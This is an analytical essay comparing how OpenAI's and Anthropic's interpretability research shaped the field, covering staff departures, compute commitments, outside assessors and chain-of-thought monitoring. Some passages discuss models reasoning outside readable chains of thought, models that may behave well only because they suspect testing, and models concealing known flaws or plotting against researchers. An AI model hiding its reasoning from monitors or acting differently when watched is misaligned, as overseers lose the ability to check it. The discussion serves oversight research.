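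The companies' different formats might still have led to different kinds of influence. Released code and trained models make a method easier to use, whereas essays about a research programme give outsiders problems to work on. This would fit the pattern of many researchers using OpenAI's methods but taking their questions from Anthropic. It also fits the teams' stated aims, since OpenAI wanted to make autoencoders easier to train and Anthropic wanted to lay the foundations of a field. This explanation is an inference, and no researcher seems to have proposed it.

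Releasing a tool does not guarantee that people will build on it. No outside project on the scale of EleutherAI's work with the neuron-explanation method seems to have grown out of OpenAI's Transformer Debugger. By contrast, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could investigate whether single weights are interpretable partly because OpenAI had released a weight-sparse model they could test. Similarly, Anthropic's circuit tracing spread to other organisations after the company shared its tools. In both of these cases, outsiders had an unsolved problem and the tools or models to work on it.

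## How much did staff departures matter?

Most of the people who led OpenAI's interpretability research have left the company. Chris Olah and some of his colleagues went to Anthropic in 2021, and the two researchers who led the 2023 neuron project had both left by the end of August 2024. If outside researchers take up questions because of who asks them, these departures could explain much of Anthropic's lead.

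The second wave of departures, in 2024, came too late to explain why outside researchers started working on superposition, since they were already doing so by the end of 2022. At most, these departures made it harder for OpenAI to catch up.

### From the Clarity team to Superalignment

In March 2020, Olah's Clarity team at OpenAI published *Zoom In*. According to Sizzltek's *Mechanistic interpretability*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and set up its interpretability team. Shan Carter, who co-wrote *Zoom In* with him, also moved to Anthropic. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who had studied image networks with Olah, stayed at OpenAI.

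OpenAI published its article on multimodal neurons in March 2021 and its next major interpretability work, the neuron project, 26 months later. In between, Anthropic's new team published its first articles on transformers and *Toy Models of Superposition*, and gained much of its lead in setting research questions.

The group that ended the gap grew out of OpenAI's Alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team. William Saunders worked there from 2021 to 2024. He began with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on work that people find hard to check, and helped train language models to point out mistakes in other models' writing. He then turned Cammarata's idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons into a working method. Saunders, one of the project's two leaders, had therefore come to interpretability from another kind of safety research, which may be why the project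 resembles a test of automation more than a sequel to the Circuits articles.

Saunders next managed a team of four, whose work led to the Transformer Debugger. He resigned on 15 February 2024, and OpenAI released the tool 26 days later. His departure may have made OpenAI less likely to develop it further, although nobody seems to have given that as a reason.

Ilya Sutskever and then Jan Leike, the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned within a few days of each other in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would move its work into the company's wider research. The paper on the GPT-4 autoencoder appeared about three weeks later, on 6 June. In it, Gao and colleagues thank David Farhi for supporting the project after Leike and Sutskever left,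 so the research continued without the team.

More people left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that about 30 people there had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that about 16 remained. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He was no longer at OpenAI when he gave the estimate, and it covers all AGI-safety research, not only interpretability. But Goldman names ten people who had left, and four of them (Leike, Sutskever, Jeff Wu and Steven Bills) had co-written the 2023 neuron article.

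An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record but did not offer a different count. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so dissolving the team didn't end all of its research.

### Who left and who stayed

The table lists the thirteen people who wrote the 2023 neuron article, the 2024 autoencoder paper or both, and shows which of them worked on the weight-sparse models of 2025. "Not confirmed" means the person's later employment is unclear.

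| Researcher | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Later employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Bills | Yes | No | No | Left by August 2024; destination not confirmed |
| Nick Cammarata | Yes | No | No | Left on an unconfirmed date; at Goodfire by October 2026 |
| Leo Gao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still at OpenAI in November 2025 |
| Gabriel Goh | Yes | Yes | No | Not confirmed |
| Jan Leike | Yes | Yes | No | Left in May 2024 for Anthropic |
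| Dan Mossing | Yes | No | Yes | Still at OpenAI in December 2025 |
| William Saunders | Yes | No | No | Left in February 2024; later joined and left METR |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | Yes | No | Left in May 2024; co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Henk Tillman | Yes | Yes | No | Not confirmed |
| Jeff Wu | Yes | Yes | No | Left by August 2024; later at Anthropic |
| Tom Dupré la Tour | No | Yes | No | Still at OpenAI in December 2025 |
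| Alec Radford | No | Yes | No | Not confirmed |
| Rajan Troll | No | Yes | No | Not confirmed |

*Jan leike openai anthropic ai safety research*, a copy of a report that The Verge published on 28 May 2024, describes Leike's move. METR's *William Saunders* lists him as a former staff member of the organisation, which tests what AI models can do. Cammarata probably left before the autoencoder paper, since it doesn't list him as an author, but that is weak evidence because it doesn't list Mossing either, and Mossing stayed.

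The 2023 article has ten authors. At least six have left OpenAI, two were still there in late 2025, and the other two are unconfirmed. The six known to have left had major roles in the work. According to OpenAI's list of contributions, two of them, Saunders and Wu, led the project, and ideas from Leike, Cammarata, Saunders and Sutskever influenced its direction. Bills, the sixth, helped build the system for explaining and scoring neurons, ran the comparisons with human explainers and prepared the public code.

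Gao and Mossing, who stayed, had contributed infrastructure and experiments, including Gao's search for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. The loss of the people who chose the problem could help explain why outsiders used OpenAI's methods more than they pursued its questions. A company can keep improving a method without those people, but finding the next problem is harder, although Gao and Mossing did later find one.

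### The work that continued

Gao's contribution to the 2024 paper included "some early explorations into circuit sparsity". In November 2025, he was first author of a paper on weight-sparse models, and OpenAI named the project's code "circuit_sparsity". The details of the early experiments are not public, so the link between them and the 2025 project is an inference, but the project seems to have begun before the Superalignment team broke up, or soon afterwards.

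Mossing was the last author of the 2025 paper, a position that usually goes to a project's senior researcher. By then he led OpenAI's mechanistic interpretability team, according to t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*. He had also co-written the 2024 announcement of the Transformer Debugger, so he worked on published interpretability research in all three years, although he was not an author of the autoencoder paper. Dupré la Tour co-wrote both the autoencoder paper and the 2025 study of misaligned personas, and then wrote the post on attribution with Mossing.

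This work went beyond maintaining old projects. In the forum post that announced the weight-sparse models, Gao wrote that fully interpreting even a model as capable as GPT-3 could help in "developing a theory of cognition in general", an ambition on the scale of the Circuits articles. Elisenda Grigsby, a mathematician at Boston College, told reporters that the method could have an important influence on the field, and Lee Sharkey, by then at Goodfire, thought the project had the right target.

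OpenAI was still looking for interpretability researchers in 2026. Its advertisement *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), dated 7 March, sought someone to "develop and publish research" and carry out a plan in mechanistic interpretability. The advertisement doesn't give the team's size or show that OpenAI hired anyone. But Atkinson and Feucht were only partly right when they described the OpenAI team as "departed" in December 2024.

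The safety organisation around the team remained unstable. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and that the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety figure whom Gao and colleagues thank in the 2025 paper, also left later. None of these changes ended the interpretability team, but they may have made it harder to plan research that takes years.

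Jacob Coxon, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, has since left OpenAI. He is almost certainly the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were racing towards superintelligence. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* says that he had co-written interpretability research at OpenAI, though it does not name the paper. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had joined Anthropic from OpenAI only four months before resigning, so he would have been at OpenAI when the paper appeared.

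Coxon was not mainly an interpretability researcher. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon spent his three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching how to train models. His departure from OpenAI is therefore a poor example of OpenAI losing interpretability staff, and his brief time at Anthropic is weak evidence about how stable its interpretability team is.

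### How stable was Anthropic's team?

Author lists allow a rough comparison. *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) and Anthropic's main paper on circuit tracing (March 2025) share ten authors, according to the reference list in the weight-sparse paper.

| | OpenAI, 2023 to 2024 | OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months between papers | 13 | 30 | 17 |
| Authors of the earlier paper | 10 | 10 | 25 |
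| Also authors of the later paper | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Share | 60% | 20% | 40% |

By this measure, OpenAI's team was more stable than Anthropic's at first. But people credited on a paper may have left before it comes out. Of the six people on both the 2023 and 2024 OpenAI papers, Leike and Sutskever resigned before the autoencoder paper appeared, and Wu left within three months of its release. OpenAI's 20% is also hard to compare with Anthropic's 40% because it covers a period nearly twice as long.

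Author lists can also exaggerate turnover. Someone missing from a later paper may have worked on another project, as Dupré la Tour did in 2025. Anthropic's list of 25 names probably includes people who helped with one project but weren't on the core team.

Ten people appear on both Anthropic papers, and *Towards Monosemanticity* lists them as its first seven and last three authors. In machine learning, the people who did most of the work usually come first and the senior researchers last. Anthropic therefore kept the core of its team, including Olah and Carter, while OpenAI lost both leaders of its 2023 project.

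Anthropic also added people. The circuit-tracing paper has 27 authors, 17 of whom had not worked on *Towards Monosemanticity*. These 17 appear to include Hoagy Cunningham, who was first author on the sparse-autoencoder paper that came out shortly before Anthropic's. If so, Anthropic had hired someone already working on its questions. A team whose work is widely read by outsiders probably finds such people more easily, so part of Anthropic's stability may be a result of its influence.

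### Did influence follow the people?

Olah's career is the best evidence that staff departures mattered, since his teams set many of the field's questions, first at OpenAI, with the Circuits articles, and then at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for understanding neural networks from the inside. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, and he admits that having worked at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic affects his view.

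OpenAI was the same company before and after 2021, but it set fewer of the questions that the field worked on after Olah left. If the company's name, money and models had been enough to maintain its influence, that influence should have fallen less.

The comparison doesn't include a period in which Anthropic's interpretability team worked without Olah. Anthropic may have given the team time and resources that another company would not have, and those could have made its work influential under a different leader. Olah's earlier success at OpenAI makes this less likely, but the field was much smaller then, so it was easier for one person to shape the questions everyone worked on.

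Members of the early team who stayed at OpenAI also influenced its later work. The two OpenAI methods that outsiders have probably used most since 2021, neuron explanations and TopK autoencoders, started with suggestions from Cammarata and Goh. This suggests that the early team's influence extended well beyond Olah. It also weakens the claim that his departure took away everything OpenAI needed to lead the field, since at least two experienced researchers remained.

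In 2024, Leike and Wu both left OpenAI for Anthropic, which could have widened the gap by weakening one team and strengthening the other. There is little sign that this happened in interpretability. Leike led broader alignment research at Anthropic, much as he had at OpenAI, and Anthropic had published *Scaling Monosemanticity* a week before The Verge reported his move. The departures may have slowed OpenAI, whose next large interpretability study came a year after the autoencoder paper, but Anthropic's agenda was already well established.

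Influence does not always depend on a large or stable team, as Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's forum post on sparse autoencoders shows. OpenAI's weight-sparse paper had six authors, and only Gao and Mossing had worked on the neuron project, yet it raised more new questions for outsiders than the larger team's 2024 paper.

A departure can spread a team's influence. After Neel Nanda left Anthropic, he recommended its papers in his reading lists. Olah similarly kept spreading the ideas in the Circuits articles after he left OpenAI, though under Anthropic's name. OpenAI's researchers also kept talking to former colleagues. The 2023 OpenAI team thanked Olah for discussing the direction of its project, and the weight-sparse paper thanked both him and Wu. OpenAI lost these people's labour and much of the credit for their later ideas, but it could still ask for their advice.

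The 2021 departures probably mattered a good deal, and the 2024 departures much less. But the 2021 departures are a better explanation for the end of the Circuits work than for OpenAI's long delay in starting something comparable. OpenAI still had Cammarata and Goh, and it could have hired others to work with them. Few people had the right experience at the time, but Anthropic built a team despite the same shortage.

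Departures are hard to separate from the company's priorities. Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about what the company should put first, and that dispute led him to leave. Kokotajlo suspected that others had similar motives but could not speak for all of them. Cammarata's case may be different. He came away from interpretability pessimistic about its progress, which need not have had anything to do with OpenAI's plans. He does not seem to have explained publicly why he left.

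## How much did OpenAI's research priorities matter?

In August 2022, a month before Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, OpenAI acknowledged that it was "currently underinvested" in interpretability. The statement is in the list of limitations at the end of *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI's plan for making AI systems follow human intentions. Leike and Wu, who worked on the neuron project the following year, wrote the plan with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

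By its own account, OpenAI was neglecting interpretability just as outside researchers began working on questions Anthropic had raised. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's priorities affected its influence. The better-known dispute over computing power came later, after Anthropic had taken the lead.

### A way to automate alignment research

The 2022 plan concentrated on the training signal, the feedback that developers use to adjust a model. It had three "pillars":

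1. Train AI systems with human feedback.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research.

Interpretability doesn't supply a training signal, so it had no obvious place in the plan. OpenAI also had measurable results from the first two pillars. People preferred InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, to a model 100 times larger without that training, and the extra training took less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. In another experiment, people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model.

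When the neuron project appeared in May 2023, OpenAI placed it under the third pillar because the company wanted to "automate the alignment research work itself". That goal helps explain the project's design. The Circuits team had studied how a network works, but the neuron project also tested whether GPT-4 could do part of a researcher's job. Outsiders could reuse the procedure without sharing any view about what neurons or features are, which may be one reason it spread so widely as a method.

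Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave interpretability another purpose. The new team, led by Sutskever and Leike, had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and have it do most of the work. The team would develop a training method, validate the resulting model, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its techniques detected them. Automated interpretability was part of the validation step, where it would be used to search for "problematic internals".

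Leike told Filan (2023), in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that training methods make a model behave well, while validation methods provide independent evidence of whether it is trustworthy. Developers therefore shouldn't train a model to pass the validation tests. A model would fail validation if researchers looked inside it and found signs that it was plotting against them.

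He called interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for alignment. He thought there was a good chance of solving the problem by studying behaviour alone, and he couldn't see how understanding a model would by itself make a superintelligent one safe. But he also thought it would be "crazy not to try", since researchers can record every neuron in a model and change any value.

With one behavioural method he described, researchers might learn what a model knows without reading its neurons. They put a subtle bug into some code, train one copy of the model to tell the flawed version from the original, and ask another copy to write a critique. If the first copy identifies the flawed version 90% of the time but the second mentions the bug only 60% of the time, the 30-point difference suggests that the model often knows about flaws it doesn't report.

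Leike argued that such training should be able to find the knowledge wherever the network stores it. If one neuron held the answer, each yes-or-no example could at best rule out half of the candidates, so 19 examples could be enough to pick it out of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. He stressed that networks don't work this way. Still, if the method is reliable, it could reveal hidden knowledge without anyone having to understand the computation behind it.

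In the same interview, Leike said he would be impressed if someone discovered something new about a reward model the size of GPT-4. Reward models score a language model's answers during training with human feedback. He thought nobody had yet produced a "slam dunk" interpretability result on language models. A year later, OpenAI applied an autoencoder at GPT-4's scale, but to the language model itself rather than a reward model.

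### The promised computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised the Superalignment effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which excluded any compute it secured later. The wording did not specify how to divide this between years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, a small allocation in the first year would not have broken the promise.

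But about six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources supported his account and said the problem worsened after the board tried to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. All the sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

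Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying the company had to "keep elevating our safety work". Kahn describes their plan as a shift from theoretical work on future models towards testing models already in development. He quotes nothing from them about the 20%.

It is unclear how much the shortage hurt interpretability, because the Superalignment team also worked on supervising models and on how their training generalises, and Kahn's sources don't say which projects it affected. The GPT-4 autoencoder is plausibly one of them, since Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to finish training it. With more compute, they could have trained a better autoencoder, but it would still have come almost two years after *Toy Models of Superposition* and addressed much the same question.

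Staff numbers also suggest that OpenAI gave priority to aligning its current models. The Superalignment team had about 25 people left when the company dissolved it in May 2024. A year earlier, Leike had told Filan that probably more than a hundred people, and perhaps hundreds, were working on aligning current models. This work had once been part of the alignment team's job, but ChatGPT's success had turned it into a large product effort.

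### Chain of thought as a rival

By June 2024, OpenAI was describing the practical value of interpretability differently. It hoped the GPT-4 latents would help it monitor and steer models in the short term, according to Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks*. Later that year, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are much easier to monitor because a person or another model can read their chains of thought.

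When OpenAI announced its weight-sparse models in November 2025, it compared mechanistic interpretability with monitoring chains of thought. It called monitoring "immediately useful" because chains of thought seemed to be informative about behaviour such as deception, but it called relying on them completely a "brittle strategy" that might stop working over time. It said mechanistic interpretability had "so far been less immediately useful", but could in principle explain a model's behaviour more completely and with fewer assumptions. For example, someone who has reverse-engineered the computation does not have to assume that the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning.

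OpenAI's warning soon became relevant to its own products. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of 2026, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks.) In an independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the next best model succeeded half the time, Astra would succeed about 90% of the time.

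Part of the reason seems to be that Astra's architecture sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, which lets the model do more computation before it writes each token. Understanding AI gives the example of a 100-layer model that runs through its layers twice and might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers.

Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI executive, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he too was worried about monitorability. His reply puts a limit on how much the architecture has changed, but it is consistent with the system card, because even a modest change in depth could make the written reasoning less informative.

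### Outside assessors in 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's part is the most directly about interpretability. Its researchers will analyse what happens inside models during training, to find faults and improve alignment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. thezvi thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

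In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, which had built on OpenAI's neuron-explanation method, describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff will be able to read the raw chains of thought of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

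Critics objected that the programme fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who complained that the assessors had narrow assignments and no access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that the details of Goodfire's role were the vaguest of the four.

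OpenAI may have wanted to buy Goodfire. IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays The Information's claim that an OpenAI executive had proposed buying the company for more than $5 billion, over four times its valuation in February 2026. OpenAI reportedly hoped that Goodfire's technology would help it understand why its models had caused several safety incidents. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several AI developers.

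If the report is right, OpenAI had come to value interpretability highly by the summer of 2026. But paying for outside expertise is different from setting a research agenda. Goodfire has its own programme, including Cammarata's work on whether single neurons have clear meanings, so the company may influence what OpenAI studies.

### Anthropic's commitment

Interpretability is more central at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's interpretability team aims to "discover and understand how large language models work internally" as a foundation for safety, according to a quote in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In the 2023 plan, automated interpretability was one of several ways to check a model that OpenAI would train by other means.

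In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei set a public goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The same month, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, and Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable (Silicon Valley Daily, *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*, 2025). Investors can be expected to praise the fields they invest in, and Anthropic invested only $1 million, according to IT之家, but this was reportedly its first direct investment in another start-up.

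Anthropic has also used interpretability to assess new models. Its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal representations linked to the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They wanted to know whether its good behaviour depended on that suspicion. Such work gives an interpretability team a regular reason to study the company's latest models, and outsiders an example of what a useful result might look like.

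Anthropic does not claim to have solved the problem. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on stress-testing alignment, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

Amodei's target and the dispute over compute both came too late to explain how Anthropic gained influence and OpenAI lost it. The evidence of Anthropic's commitment during the crucial period is the steady series of articles its team began publishing in 2021. Neither company seems to have published figures for its interpretability spending or staffing in those years, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

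### Did OpenAI's priorities reduce its influence?

A company that treats interpretability as one tool among several tends to choose projects that serve its other goals, and those projects change when the goals do, as happened at OpenAI. The company studied neurons in 2023 to automate alignment research, promoted autoencoders in 2024 as a way to monitor and steer models, and investigated misaligned personas in 2025 because a safety problem had appeared. Outsiders could learn from each project but would have struggled to predict the next one. Anthropic's work on superposition, features and circuits formed a more obvious sequence.

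Research priorities may also have affected the form of publication, since a team can write a long series on one question only if its company lets it work on that question for years. This is an inference from what the two companies published. No one who chose OpenAI's projects seems to have described their effect on outsiders this way.

OpenAI's priorities may not explain everything. Its Circuits team set much of the field's agenda in 2020, although nothing suggests that interpretability was the company's main concern then either. A small team with a clear programme and some freedom may be enough to set an agenda. The weight-sparse models also gave outsiders new questions, even though OpenAI announced them in the same post where it called mechanistic interpretability less immediately useful.

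OpenAI's defenders could also say that it set an agenda on a different subject, the reading of chains of thought, which OpenAI called a form of interpretability in a 2025 post. On that broad definition, the comparison with Anthropic looks much more even. Outsiders now measure how well models reason without writing anything down, and Understanding AI reports that many safety researchers regard chains of thought as a lifeline. OpenAI has encouraged this work by releasing its own tests of monitorability. But the evidence that outsiders took this question from OpenAI is weaker than the evidence that they took superposition from Anthropic. Once several companies had models that reasoned in readable text, researchers would probably have studied that text anyway. Reading what a model writes also does not reverse-engineer its computations, so this work does not reduce Anthropic's lead in mechanistic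 interpretability.

OpenAI may also have been right to invest modestly in interpretability. Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results against simpler methods, and Understanding AI judges that mechanistic interpretability has produced few practical techniques for supervising models. A company that needed to catch misbehaviour in 2025 had good reason to start with chains of thought. However, even a sensible decision to invest modestly could still have reduced OpenAI's influence on the field. The disappointing results of 2025 also cannot explain why OpenAI underinvested in 2022. OpenAI itself listed that underinvestment as a limitation of its plan and tried to correct it by hiring.

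Astra makes the judgement harder to defend for the future. Mechanistic interpretability is the main alternative if chains of thought become less informative, and it takes years to develop. OpenAI's researchers have continued to work on it, but the company has also turned to Goodfire for help.
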